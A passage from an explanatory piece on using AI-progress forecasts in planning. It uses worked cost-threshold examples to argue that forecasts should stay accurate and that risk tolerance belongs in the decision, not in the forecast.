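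The difference in costs matters, but it should affect the plan rather than the forecast. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million, and lacking it when it is needed would cost $10 million. Building it makes sense if the chance of needing it is above 10% ($1 million divided by $10 million). If it would be needed only once a model reaches a time horizon of 4,000 hours, the invented forecast gives a 13% chance of needing it. The planner should therefore build it, even though the median forecast is below 4,000 hours. If the loss would be only $5 million, the threshold rises to 20% and the planner should wait.

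A forecaster who raises the 13% to 25% to be on the safe side has counted the consequences of error twice, and the planner would now build the safeguard in both cases. The inflated figure would also mislead everyone else who uses the forecast. A bank that lends for data centres has the opposite worry, because it loses most if growth stops. It needs an accurate probability for the lower tail, and can respond to the 22% chance of a slowdown by asking for faster repayment.

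Plans also differ in how long they can wait for evidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest basing security measures on the shorter plausible timelines and on what models have been shown to do, before companies release them widely. Governments can base help for displaced workers on measured effects on jobs and wages, but they have to build the means of delivering it years earlier. Support for research can continue whatever the forecast.
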